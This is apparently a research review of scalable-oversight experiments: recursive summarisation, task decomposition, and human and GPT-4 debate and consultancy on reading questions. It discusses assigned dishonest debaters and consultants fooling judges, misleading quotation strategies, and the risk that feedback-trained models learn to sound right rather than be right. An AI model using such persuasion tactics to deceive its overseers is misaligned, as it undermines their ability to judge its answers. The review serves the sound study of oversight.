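OpenAI built much larger trees to summarise novels. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) used a fixed program to cut each book into about 200 passages of roughly 600 tokens (words or parts of words). A version of GPT-3 summarised each passage. It then summarised those summaries in groups of 10 to 13, which left about 20, and continued with groups of up to eight until one summary covered the whole book. The trees usually had a depth of three and occasionally four or more.

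The aim was to let people train the model without reading the books. Reading a book took a person more than 12 hours on average, and writing a summary took over an hour more. Judging or writing a single piece was more than 50 times faster.

People checked summaries at every level, but only against the text the model had been given. At the lowest level that text was the book itself, but at higher levels it was other summaries, which might already be wrong. In *Pride and Prejudice*, for example, someone asks for a character's hand for a dance, and the model wrote that he asked for her hand in marriage. A person checking the next level would have had to treat the marriage proposal as a fact.

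For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the summaries from one to seven. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored six and more than 15% scored five, but on average they were much worse than human summaries. Ratings for whole books were also well below those for any single step in the tree. Wu and colleagues attributed this to errors accumulating at each level.

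Another test gives some idea of how much was lost at the last level of summarizing. A separate model answered questions about books using either the final summary or the summaries one level below it. It scored 18.5 with the final summary and 21.0 with the lower ones, on a measure of overlap with the correct answers. The difference doesn't reflect error alone, because the lower summaries contain more text, but losing detail is one way a tree goes wrong.

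The model lost detail partly because it had no information about which details would matter later. In a small trial, the researchers included the question in every step of the tree so that the model could keep whatever seemed relevant. They then found the right answer in 29 of 100 final outputs, compared with 10 of 100 ordinary summaries. But every new question requires running the whole tree again. This method also may not help with something like growing resentment between two characters, if each sign of it is too minor to mention in a chapter summary.

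Training on the upper levels was disappointing. A model trained only on the first group of passages and their combined summary did about as well as one trained on whole trees, and the last whole-tree model was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues had several possible explanations and couldn't rule out a bug. One possible explanation was that people agreed less about which summary was better when the summaries they worked from were incoherent. If so, bad summaries at the bottom of a tree also make the human judgments higher up less useful.

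### Questions about scientific papers

Ought returned to factored cognition by having models answer questions about scientific papers. Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023), in *Iterated Decomposition*, started with a two-step program in which one model picked the most relevant paragraph and another answered from it. The developers ran the program on papers for which they had the correct answers, checked the record of each run for the step that had failed, and improved that step or split it into smaller steps.

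| Task | Original program | Best program |
|---|---|---|
| Did a medical trial use a placebo? | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? | 25% | 65% |
| How well did participants keep to the treatment? | 53% | 70% |
| Questions about language-processing papers | 38% | 69% |

The longest branch of the published placebo tree has a depth of four. The program decided whether there was a placebo by looking at the groups in the trial. It identified those groups by ranking the paragraphs by relevance, which it did by comparing two at a time. In a shallower branch, the program asked the model whether each paragraph showed that the trial used a placebo, then combined the answers.

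Almost all the improvement on the yes-or-no question came from the shallower branch. Whenever the model found a likely placebo group on the longer branch, it also decided that participants might have been able to tell which group they were in, so it answered "unclear". A simple keyword search scored 94% on the same question, so answering it hardly required a tree, but the search described the placebo correctly only 10% of the time.

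The records also show that the original program failed to describe the placebo in 15 trials. In 14 of them, this was because it had already wrongly decided that there was no placebo.

On the question about keeping to the treatment, the original program made 64 errors. In 51 of them, the first step chose the wrong paragraph and the program wrongly answered that the paper didn't mention the subject. Giving the program the right paragraphs raised its accuracy from 53% to 77%, so the answering step was still wrong about a quarter of the time. Better paragraph selection raised accuracy to 61%, but adding a third step to discard irrelevant paragraphs lowered it to 54%, as did adding a step to fill in missing context. Of the changes to the program, showing the model solved examples worked best, with 70% accuracy.

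Reppert and colleagues cite research by Press and colleagues in which models that answered every subquestion correctly still got the overall question wrong about 40% of the time.

In these experiments, people checked the steps while developing the program, and they always had the correct answer. A judge in a debate, by contrast, may see a wrong answer without knowing there is an error to look for. The results show that developers can find a good way to split up a task when they can measure success, but not that a person could supervise the same steps on a question nobody has answered yet.

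### Models that choose how to recurse

In *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025), the model itself decides how to divide the work. It receives a long text as a variable in a programming environment and writes code to search the text, split it and call other models on the pieces. The researchers set only a maximum depth. At depth zero the model can't call other models, at depth one it can, and at greater depths the models it calls can also call others.

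They tested this with GPT-5, using the smaller GPT-5-mini for the calls:

| Task | GPT-5 alone | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a code repository | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 58.0 |
| Questions about 1,000 documents | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| Labelling and counting entries (OOLONG) | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| Comparing pairs of entries (OOLONG-Pairs) | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |

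Most of the improvement on the first two tasks came from the programming environment, since GPT-5 did nearly as well without calling other models. In the counting task, one level of calls made a large difference and further levels made almost none. The rise from 56% to 58% is one question out of 50. Only the pair-comparison task kept improving with depth. It requires looking at nearly every pair of entries, so the work grows with the square of the number of entries, and there is more to gain from dividing it again. However, this task had only 20 questions, and the depths are limits that the model may not have reached.

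In a smaller replication, *Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026), a second level of recursion made one of two open-weight models less accurate. Without recursion, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2 both found a phrase hidden in a long text every time. DeepSeek's accuracy fell to 85% at depth one and 70% at depth two, while its average time per question rose from 3.6 seconds to 89 and then 345. Kimi's accuracy was 90% at both depths.

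On the OOLONG counting task, Kimi fell from 87% without recursion to 60% at depth one and 55% at depth two. DeepSeek scored zero without recursion, 42% at depth one and 34% at depth two. The zero is misleading because DeepSeek had found the answers but hadn't written them in the required format. Each condition had 20 questions and was run once, so the drop from depth one to depth two amounts to fewer than two questions for either model.

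Wang's texts were at most half as long as those in the GPT-5 counting test, so there was less reason to divide them. The two studies therefore conflict less than they appear to from their scores. The replication is more useful for showing how some runs failed. In one, DeepSeek had to find "special magic numbers" in a text, but at depth two it stopped using the text and listed 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, which are magic numbers in nuclear physics.

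### Training a prover and an estimator

Subquestions also drifted away from the original question in *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026), the first published attempt to train models in prover-estimator debate. In this format, a prover splits its claim into subclaims and an estimator assigns each one a probability of being true. The study used multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long, and each debate started with the claim that a particular answer was correct.

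The debate ended when it reached a simple claim or a maximum depth. A stronger model, either GPT-5-mini or Gemini Flash 2.0, then stood in for the human judge and checked the last claim several times, and the majority verdict was used.

Guan and Hou limited both depth and branching to save computation but didn't publish the limits. The one debate they printed has a depth of two. They said their trees were too shallow to include the long chains of dependent subclaims in which obfuscated arguments are most likely to occur.

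Both debaters started as copies of a very small model, Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters. The estimator learned to bring its probabilities closer to the stronger model's verdicts. Its penalty was the squared difference, so it would lose 0.25 points by always answering 50%. The prover earned a reward for finding subclaims that the estimator had misjudged and for breaking claims down in ways that led to the correct answer.

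These rewards differ from those in the theory, where the prover gains by predicting the direction of the estimator's inconsistencies. Guan and Hou describe no such prediction in their protocol. They also allowed the estimator to treat subclaims as independent, although the defence against obfuscated arguments relies on stating how the subclaims depend on one another.

The agents learned very little. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its errors still varied widely between training rounds. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and the measured difference between its behavior and the original model's stayed almost constant. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better. The largest took four days to train for 120 rounds.

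In the printed debate, which used the three-billion-parameter model, the first subclaim represents the original claim poorly, and the second has little to do with the first. The estimator put every subclaim close to 50%, even though it had access to the passage. A verdict on the last claim in such a debate gives almost no information about the original answer, so the rewards that depend on it are mostly noise.

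Guan and Hou concluded that incentives which favour honesty in theory may not produce it when models learn by gradual adjustment. In their abstract, they make the stronger claim that agents learned to exploit weaknesses in the estimator, which is hard to reconcile with a prover that barely changed. An experiment can show that incentives are bad only if the agent responds to them, and here the models may have been too weak to break down a claim about a long text.

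The experiment also doesn't show whether the protocol prevents obfuscated arguments, because Guan and Hou included no arguments with deliberately hidden flaws. They described two comparison conditions, a direct answer and an ordinary recursive debate, but reported no results for either and no accuracy for the final answers. They sensibly plan to first make sure that the verdicts at the bottom are reliable and the subclaims relevant, then train the estimator separately, and only then train the two together.

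### Other debate trees

A few other systems have models debate in a tree, but don't assign one debater a correct answer and the other an incorrect one. In *Tree-of-Debate* (Kargupta, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), two models argued about which of two scientific papers made the better contribution. A moderator chose three subtopics at each node and decided after each debate whether to go deeper, up to a depth of three. A full tree would have 39 debates below the original topic. The goal was to summarize how the papers differ, so there was no correct verdict to score.

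*Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) compares two depths directly. Five models looked for different kinds of weakness in a paper, such as poor methods or missing details. Another model defended the paper against each criticism, and the critic then revised or withdrew the criticism. A moderator could then ask for more specific criticisms, at most two under each original one. The researchers compared the results with weaknesses that reviewers and later papers had pointed out.

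Going from depth zero to depth one raised the share of known weaknesses found from 15% to 36%, and the share of criticisms that matched a known weakness from 21% to 40%. At depth two, the average number of new branches per paper rose from 5.2 to 14.8, but the share of known weaknesses found rose only to 37%, and the share of criticisms that matched one fell to 22%.

Part of this fall comes from the scoring. The deeper criticisms were often narrower versions of ones the system had already made, and a narrow criticism may be correct without matching a reviewer's broader one. The researchers examined 100 unmatched criticisms from the normal version of the system and judged that 40 were real weaknesses described too specifically. Even so, a reader would have had to read many more criticisms and would have learned very little from the extra ones.

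Recursion is easier to trust when each piece can be checked reliably. When *Hilbert*, a system for writing mathematical proofs, can't prove a theorem directly, it splits the theorem into smaller goals. A formal verifier identifies incorrect proofs, so their errors don't carry over to the levels above.

Very few experiments on recursive debate in natural language report both the depth of the debates and how often the judge was right. The experiments that Li and colleagues cited in October 2026 had rounds but no recursion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that a judge may need to read only a tiny part of a debate, but they listed as an open problem whether this holds for debates between real language models.

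## New York University's reading debates, with fixed turns and with judges who chose when to stop

Researchers at New York University (NYU) published three experiments in 2022 and 2023 in which some people argued about short stories and others judged the arguments. In the first two, the researchers fixed the number of turns in advance, and judges did no better with the arguments than without them. In the third, judges chose when to stop, and they were right more often after debate than after consultancy. All three tested rounds of argument rather than recursion, in which a disputed subclaim becomes the subject of the next stage.

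### Questions about stories

All three experiments used QuALITY, a set of reading comprehension questions. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021, *QuALITY*) hired 22 writers to read English texts of about 5,000 tokens and write ten four-choice questions about each. Most of the texts were old science fiction stories. Other people then answered the questions. Some read the whole text without a time limit, while others had 40 seconds to skim it or search for keywords and five more seconds to choose an answer.

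A question counted as hard if most of the hurried readers got it wrong, and half of the 6,737 questions were hard. New readers with no time limit got 93.5% of all questions right by majority vote, and 89.1% of the hard ones.

These questions suit debate because the researchers know the answers but a judge who hasn't read the obscure story can't. The debaters can also quote the text, so an argument can end in direct evidence. But a single quotation often isn't enough, since readers said that 81% of the hard questions required at least a long paragraph or two of context.

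The debaters' advantage over the judge is narrow, though. They have read a story that the judge could also understand in half an hour, whereas OpenAI's physics debaters had to explain concepts that the judge had never learned.

### One round of arguments

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) reduced each question to two options, the right answer and a tempting wrong one. Fourteen professional writers read the stories. For each question, one writer defended one option in at most 500 characters and chose one to three supporting quotations of up to 250 characters each, and another writer did the same for the other option. Each debate lasted one round, with one turn per side, and neither side replied to the other.

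The judges were 194 workers on Mechanical Turk. They had 90 seconds with the full text of the story, and clicking on a quotation took them to the right place in it. Each worker judged some questions with only the story, some with the story and the quotations, and some with the arguments as well. The published accuracy figures depend on how the researchers had picked the wrong option:

| Who found the wrong option tempting | Story only | Story and quotations | Story, quotations and arguments |
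|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried and full readers | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Hurried readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Full readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

The quotations raised accuracy by four to ten percentage points. When judges also saw the arguments, accuracy was two to five points lower than with quotations alone. Parrish and colleagues concluded only that the arguments had no clear effect.

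Mistrust is a more plausible reason than the time limit. Of 91 workers who answered a survey, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them too misleading. Those who used the arguments weren't significantly more accurate than those who ignored them. The time limit probably wasn't the main reason, because half of the workers who saw arguments answered within 57 seconds, and in pilots with limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds, the extra time helped most when there were no arguments to read.

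Judges also responded to an argument's length and number of quotations, which had nothing to do with the truth. They were about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose an answer for every ten extra words in its argument, and 4.2 points more likely for every extra quotation. Neither writer could reply to the other, so nobody pointed out when a long argument was wrong.

### A second round of counter-arguments

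*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) next added a reply from each side. New writers were hired to attack the existing arguments and could add further quotations. Each debate therefore had two rounds, or four turns.

One question was about the main concern of an alien ship that has trapped some passengers. The right answer was that it wants to deliver them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer named bounty hunters instead. In the first round, the argument for the right answer pointed out that the story never mentions bounty hunters. In the second round, the counter-argument for that answer repeated this point and added a quotation in which the masters only want to question and examine the passengers. The other side replied that the ship was a trap, so its masters were probably bounty hunters. The second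 round therefore added one useful piece of evidence, but much of it repeated what the judge had already read.

The judges were better than in the first experiment. The researchers hired 32 freelancers for a pilot and kept the 16 who did best. They had five minutes to read the story and make each judgment. They answered once after the first arguments and again after the counter-arguments. In the comparison condition, they saw quotations without arguments.

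Judges could also abstain. At first, the payments made this worthwhile for anyone less than 60% sure, but judges rarely did it, partly because some disliked seeming indecisive. The researchers then changed the payments so that judges should abstain unless they were at least 75% sure. The last column below leaves out the abstentions:

| Payments | What judges saw | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct among answers given |
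|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Quotations, first judgment | 74.8% | 17.1% | 8.0% | 81% |
| Simple | Quotations, second judgment | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 81% |
| Simple | Arguments | 72.8% | 20.4% | 6.8% | 78% |
| Simple | Arguments and counter-arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% | 78% |
| Favouring abstention | Quotations, first judgment | 63.3% | 13.7% | 23.0% | 82% |
| Favouring abstention | Quotations, second judgment | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% | 83% |
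| Favouring abstention | Arguments | 60.6% | 13.3% | 26.1% | 82% |
| Favouring abstention | Arguments and counter-arguments | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% | 83% |

Under the simple payments, judges were slightly less accurate with arguments than without them, and the second round didn't help. When the payments favoured abstention, this small difference disappeared. None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant. The degrees of freedom in one of the tests imply that it included only 13 judges, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

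Bad writing doesn't explain the result very well. The researchers read all the arguments for four of the stories and gave them average scores above seven out of ten. They also found that 85% to 90% of the counter-arguments answered the argument they were attacking. Some questions were a poor fit for debate, however. If a question asks about a story's mood, both answers may be partly right, and a second round of argument won't make one of them false.

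The judges' access to the story matters more. Five minutes is enough time to look up several quotations and read around them, though not to read 5,000 tokens carefully. A judge who can do that has less need for a debater to point out misleading quotations. The experiment therefore shows that two rounds of argument added nothing for judges who had quotations and could briefly check the source. It didn't test how judges would do if they had to depend on the debaters.

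### Judges who never saw the story

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) withheld the story from the judge. They also chose harder questions from QuALITY, which every reader without a time limit had answered correctly but which had required more than a sentence or two of context. In 91% of debates, the judge's first estimate was between 45% and 55%, so judges usually began with little idea which answer was right.

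The 19 participants took turns as debaters and judges. Twelve of them were undergraduates from NYU's debate team. A debate went as follows:

1. The judge reads the question and the two answers, and says how likely each one is.
2. Both debaters write an opening speech without seeing the other's.
3. The judge gives new probabilities, comments or asks questions, and decides whether to continue.
4. If the debate continues, the two debaters speak one after the other, and the judge decides again.

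Each speech could have up to 750 characters, of which at most 250 could be quotations from the story. The software highlighted the quotations so that the judge knew they were copied word for word. The judge could trust nothing else in a speech, because debaters could make false claims about the story. They could also quote a sentence in a misleading way.

The team settled on these rules after pilots in late 2022. In some pilot debates, the judge stayed silent and the debaters continued until both agreed to stop, close to the ending Irving and colleagues had proposed in 2018. This worked badly because debaters weren't sure whether they had already refuted a point and could be lured into arguing about it again. Honest debaters also often stopped too early, because they knew the story and overestimated how convincing their case was to someone who didn't. To address both problems, the team let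 the judge speak and decide when to stop.

The comparison condition was consultancy, in which a lone expert defended the wrong answer half the time and the judge again decided when to stop. The consultant got the two debaters' combined allowance of 1,500 characters per round, including 500 of quotations, so the judge could receive as much text and evidence per round as in a debate.

Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to get higher ratings. If the raters can't tell whether an answer is true, the model may learn to sound right instead of being right. A consultant with the wrong answer also tries to sound right. A real model might well be right more than half the time, though, so beating consultancy doesn't prove that debate is better than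 asking a mostly honest assistant.

### Accuracy, rounds and evidence

The team also ran both conditions with GPT-4 in place of the human experts. People judged in all four:

| | Human debate | Human consultancy | GPT-4 debate | GPT-4 consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 154 | 96 | 87 | 76 |
| Judge accuracy | 84% | 74% | 78% | 80% |
| Average rounds (standard deviation) | 2.7 (1.1) | 4.0 (2.4) | 3.8 (2.6) | 4.2 (3.8) |
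| Characters written per round | 1,319 | 1,004 | 1,188 | 926 |
| New quotations per round, in characters | 362 | 402 | 127 | 169 |

Judges of human debates did ten points better than judges of human consultancies. The difference is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), and the data are compatible with a true advantage anywhere from about zero to 21 points. The result remained barely significant after the team allowed for differences between judges. The comparison was also uneven, because the team began collecting debates in February 2023 but only developed consultancy in June, so participants had much more practice at judging debates.

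The 84% accuracy is also below the 90% that OpenAI aimed for in 2019. Some of the shortfall comes from the questions. The debaters thought some of the official answers were arguable or wrong, and Michael and colleagues used the debaters' ratings to estimate that a perfect judge would score about 92.5%.

Consultancy failed mainly when the consultant was lying. Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. GPT-4 was much worse at deceiving judges, who were more accurate when it defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%). That explains why consultancy with GPT-4 looks better than consultancy with people, and suggests that debate's advantage depends on the experts being good at deception.

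According to the paper's abstract, debates were 68% as long as consultancies, which matches the ratio of rounds (2.7 against 4.0). But debaters wrote more in each round, so the experts' text was only around 11% shorter in debates, at about 3,600 characters compared with 4,000 in consultancies. The difference in evidence was larger, with debaters revealing 3.5% of a story on average and consultants 5.8%. Judges of debates did better despite seeing less of the text, perhaps because a claim without a quotation is easier to believe when the opponent leaves it unchallenged.

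The story "The Cool War" shows how differently the rounds could go. In it, a Russian spy called Pashkov sells weapons to two Cubans, and the question is why. The right answer is that he wants to use them as scapegoats. The wrong answer is that he wants them to cause trouble for the Americans, and a good quotation supports it, because he tells the Cubans that he favours any disturbance near the United States.

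In the human debate, the judge leaned towards the wrong answer after the first round. The honest debater then showed that Pashkov later planted an invoice in a stolen car, and that the invoice had been taken from the Cubans. The dishonest debater had no reply, and the judge stopped after three rounds, 99% sure of the right answer. In the human consultancy, the consultant defended the wrong answer and never mentioned the planted invoice. The judge asked for evidence on the other side, the first and last 500 characters of the story, and Pashkov's private thoughts. After 11 rounds, the judge still chose the wrong answer, with 60% confidence.

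The GPT-4 debate on the same question lasted seven rounds, in which both debaters kept returning to the same quotation about the United States. The judge called the debate circular and ended it, 65% sure of the right answer. The researchers picked these transcripts because they were interesting, so they aren't typical. But repetition was common in GPT-4 debates, where 35% of the quoted text had already appeared, compared with 3% in human debates.

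### What another round costs

Judges received an hourly wage, whatever they decided, and competed for a place on a leaderboard. Their score was

log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the final probability they gave to the right answer and t is the number of times they chose to continue. A judge who stops at 50% scores −1. A judge who is 99% sure scores almost zero if right and −6.6 if wrong. As with OpenAI's 2020 score for debaters, exaggeration costs points on average.

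Without the penalty, a judge could keep going until the debaters had quoted the whole story. The stories were about 27,700 characters long, so at 500 characters a round this would take at least 56 rounds. The penalty for that many rounds would be about 2.8 points, far more than the judge would lose by guessing.

For a judge whose confidence matches their accuracy, another round is worthwhile only if the expected improvement in score at least offsets the penalty. At 84% confidence, the expected score before the penalty is −0.63, and at 86% it is −0.58. A judge at 84% must therefore expect another round to add as much certainty as moving to about 86%. A completely undecided judge would need the equivalent of moving from 50% to 63%, because small changes near 50% hardly affect the score.

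On average, the judge shouldn't expect another round to make them more confident in the same answer, because if they could predict that, they should already be more confident. Suppose a judge at 84% thinks the next round has an 80% chance of raising this to 90% and a 20% chance of lowering it to 60%. The average is still 84%, but in either case the judge will have a better idea of how much to trust the answer. The expected gain is about 0.065 points, slightly more than the penalty for the round.

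Human debates had an average score of −0.89 on this measure, compared with −1.24 for human consultancy, −1.20 for GPT-4 debate and −1.16 for GPT-4 consultancy. Human debate was the only condition in which the average judge did better than they would have by answering 50% at the start. Judges in the other three conditions were right at least 74% of the time, but a few confident mistakes can outweigh many correct answers under a logarithmic score. Even in human debates, judges who were at least 95% confident were right only 88% of the time.

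### Stopping too early

Michael and colleagues examined every human debate in which the judge chose wrongly. The judge had stopped after one round in 25% of these debates, and immediately after changing their mind in another 8%. The percentages they give for different kinds of mistake all fit a total of 24 wrong verdicts, so the two groups would be six debates and two debates respectively.

One of the six was about "The Avenger", a story in which a superhuman called Robert kills a man called Peter. The judge had to decide whether cold logic had completely won Robert over or he still had feelings about the killing. The honest debater quoted a line about a tear running down Robert's cheek. The dishonest debater quoted Robert saying that he doesn't understand hate, fear, joy or love. The judge thought a useful follow-up was unlikely and stopped, 70% sure of the wrong answer, so the honest debater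 could not respond to the second quotation. The debate ended up with the same format as the first 2022 experiment, with two arguments and no replies.

The penalty for extra rounds was too small to justify stopping so early. A judge who stopped at 99% confidence and was wrong lost as many points as they would have lost by judging about 130 more rounds. The researchers suspected that judges also wanted to avoid the time and effort of another round, which the researchers hadn't considered when choosing the penalty. They suggested making judges wait at least one more round after the first speeches or after changing their minds.

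If an extra round had reversed all of those eight wrong verdicts, accuracy would have risen from 84% to about 90%. The gain would probably have been smaller, because the dishonest debater also speaks in the extra round, and some judges who stopped early with the right answer might have changed their minds. Other problems were more common than early stopping. In 46% of the wrong verdicts, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, and in 38%, the judge had overlooked a clear argument.

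### Why accuracy by round would be misleading

The judges decided which debates got an extra round, so comparing accuracy across debates of different lengths wouldn't show what an extra round does or how many rounds a judge needs. Anyone could make that comparison for one-round debates, two-round debates and so on, because Michael and colleagues released the transcripts.

In a hypothetical experiment, judges see 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones. On the easy ones, they are right 95% of the time after one round, feel confident, and stop. On the hard ones, they would be right only 60% of the time after one round, so they continue, and after three rounds they are right 75% of the time. The two extra rounds raise accuracy on the hard questions by 15 points, even though three-round debates end up 20 points less accurate than one-round debates.

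Real debates are harder to interpret, because judges can reasonably stop either because they are already confident or because they no longer expect to learn anything. Short debates may therefore cover both the easiest questions and some hopeless ones.

The six mistakes after one round don't settle the matter either, because the accuracy depends on how many debates ended then. If 20 did, accuracy was 70%, much worse than the overall figure, but if 40 did, it was 85%, about the same. The paper includes five human debates picked at random, which lasted three, two, three, one and two rounds. The judge reached the right answer in the one-round debate, and the wrong one in one of the three-round debates after the honest debater misread part of the story. Five debates are far too few to estimate how many of the 154 stopped after one round.

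The judges also gave probabilities after every round, so researchers could compare each judge's probabilities before and after the second round of a debate. This comparison removes the differences between questions, but it can't show what a second round would have done in debates that didn't have one.

The same difficulty arises whenever the length of a discussion depends on how it is going. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) proposes that models trying to agree on an answer stop as soon as their positions are close enough. It notes that models agree on easy questions in the first round and may still disagree on hard ones after the fifth. Stopping early is a sensible way to save computation, but it guarantees that the long discussions will be about the hard questions.

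To measure the effect of the number of rounds, researchers would have to choose it at random for each question. Some later experiments instead fix the number for every debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, for example, the debaters' instructions say that there will be three rounds. This avoids the selection problem, but debaters who know which speech is the last can lie in it without fear of a reply. In the 2023 debates, they always had to expect another round. Researchers could keep that pressure by choosing the length at random and not telling the debaters.

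### Two null results and a positive one

It would be easy to conclude from the three experiments that one or two rounds are too few and that 2.7 are enough. But the 2023 experiment differed from the earlier ones in many other ways:

| | Single-turn (2022) | Two-turn (2022) | Judge-ended (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 1 | 2 | 2.7 on average, no fixed limit |
| Judge's access to the story | 90 seconds | 5 minutes per judgment | Certified quotations only |
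| Could the judge ask questions? | No | No | Yes |
| Who argued | Freelance writers | Freelance writers | Mostly experienced debaters |
| Comparison | Story, with or without quotations | Story with quotations | Consultancy |
| Result | No clear effect | No significant effect | 84% against 74% |

Michael and colleagues thought that allowing unlimited length, letting the judge ask questions and hiding the story from the judge had all helped, but they didn't test any of these separately. The effect of hiding the story seems the most important to measure first, because a judge who can search the text already has a decent chance of finding the answer alone, and so has less to gain from a debate.

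The researchers also asked different questions in the two years. In 2022, they asked whether arguments help a judge who already has quotations from both sides. In 2023, they asked whether two opposing experts are better than one who may be lying, so both results could be true. Perhaps judges in 2023 did well mainly because an honest debater made sure they saw the right quotations, and would have done just as well with the quotations alone. Consultants quoted more of the story and still misled judges, but that doesn't rule this out, since a dishonest consultant chooses all the quotations. To find out, the team would have needed a condition in which judges without the story saw both sides' quotations and no arguments.

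Later experiments, including *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) and NYU's own work on training debaters, kept the hidden story but replaced the people with language models. In a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael said that researchers often use long stories that judges can't see as a stand-in for a real gap in expertise, because repeatable tests are hard to design. He also warned that his team's result with human participants came from only one kind of task. After many months of intensive work, Bowman (2023) doubted in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* that it would be easy to push accuracy on QuALITY much above 84%. He wanted harder questions, on which a careful judge with plenty of time and resources would still have to rely on the debaters.

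### Debates that narrowed without a rule

None of the three studies recorded the depth or branching of its arguments. In the 2022 experiments, writers answered the original question or attacked an argument about it, and the exchange ended there. In 2023, debaters could pursue any point for as long as the judge allowed, but they didn't have to choose one, and the judge always decided the original question after reading the whole debate.

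The instructions for GPT-4 resembled OpenAI's 2019 rules. GPT-4 was instructed to divide its argument into claims, subclaims and objections, and could concede or challenge each objection. But a challenged objection didn't become the subject of a new round, and GPT-4 could ignore it. Judges gave GPT-4 an average of 1.6 out of five for how well it engaged with its opponent's arguments, compared with 2.5 for human debaters.

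Human debates sometimes narrowed on their own, and not always to the right point. In a debate about "Stalemate in Space", the question was whether an official called Perat was manipulating a woman called Evelyn or she had fooled him into trusting her. The dishonest debater said that Perat had made Evelyn shoot her own father. The honest debater lied and said that she was not the killer. From the second round on, much of the debate was about who had fired the gun. After four rounds, the judge decided that the honest debater had no evidence that someone else had killed him, and chose the wrong answer with 99% confidence.

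Under OpenAI's rules, the honest debater could have conceded that Evelyn fired the gun but objected that this didn't show Perat had seen through her. The next round would then have been about that inference. In NYU's free-text debate, the judge had to decide who fired the gun and how much the shooting mattered at the same time. Unlike OpenAI, the NYU team didn't tell its judges to rule against anyone caught in a lie, because its debaters made mistakes, but the judges usually ruled that way anyway.

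Michael and colleagues didn't find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem, but their debates left little room for them. The stories were short, most disputes depended on a few quotations, and a dishonest debater had only 750 characters per turn. They also acknowledged that their debaters might have missed a strong dishonest strategy. If so, the judges' 84% accuracy would be partly due to dishonest debaters playing badly. Reading the transcripts wouldn't reveal this, because a reader would first have to think of the better strategy and then guess whether it would have fooled the judge.

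## Language-model judges and the number of rounds

Unlike a person, a language model can judge a debate about a story and then judge the same question afresh with more rounds. Fixing the number of rounds in advance also avoids the selection problem in NYU's debates, where the judge decided when to stop. In the experiments that follow, the debaters and judges had instructions for their roles but no training in debate. In most tests that varied only the number of rounds, the first round provided most of the benefit, and in some, later rounds provided none.

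### Three rounds about a hidden story

Khan, Hughes and colleagues used hard QuALITY questions for *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo read the story and argued for different answers over three rounds. Both wrote at the same time, so neither could reply to an argument until the next round. Each argument could have at most 150 words, so the whole debate could have at most 900. As at NYU, the judge never saw the story, and software verified the quotations.

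The debaters wrote 16 versions of every argument, and GPT-4-Turbo picked the most persuasive one. In consultancy, the single expert had 300 words per round, so judges could read as much as in a debate.

| What the judge saw | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and answers | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

A model judge that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time, so debate closed about 60% of the gap between having no information and having all of it. The human results come from 21 judges, who made 953 judgments about only 47 questions. Human accuracy in debate stayed between 86% and 92% in earlier trials, which used other questions. One trial compared arguments of 80 to 110 words with arguments of 300 to 350 words, so tripling the length doesn't seem to have made a large difference.

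Khan and colleagues also tested whether a judge without the story needs the arguments at all, a question NYU's experiment had left open. GPT-4-Turbo judged most accurately when it saw only the quotations from both sides. Adding the arguments lowered its accuracy, and removing the quotations lowered it further, because a dishonest debater could then invent things more easily. Debate helped this judge mainly because an honest debater found the right passages.

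Another round may help mainly when a debater adds a new quotation, but debaters often didn't. In 67% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the honest debater had used the evidence poorly, sometimes by repeating quotations from earlier rounds when better ones were available.

### Up to six rounds

In an appendix, Khan and colleagues varied the number of rounds from one to six on 400 questions. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy as a judge stayed about the same, while the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo became much less accurate after the second round. Model judges did best after one or two rounds of debate, but consultancy improved with more rounds, perhaps because a judge who keeps asking questions becomes less willing to believe the consultant.

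The main experiment had three rounds even though this test had shown no advantage for three rounds. The researchers wanted debaters to have time to criticise each other in the second round and defend themselves in the third. They also wanted to avoid the early stopping that had caused mistakes at NYU.

More rounds probably also meant more text. If the limit of 150 words per argument still applied, a six-round debate had up to 1,800 words, and a weak judge may have struggled with the length rather than with the extra replies. Khan and colleagues suggested that the dishonest debater becomes more persuasive as the debate continues. That may be true for weaker judges, but GPT-4-Turbo rated the dishonest debater's individual arguments as less convincing in later rounds.

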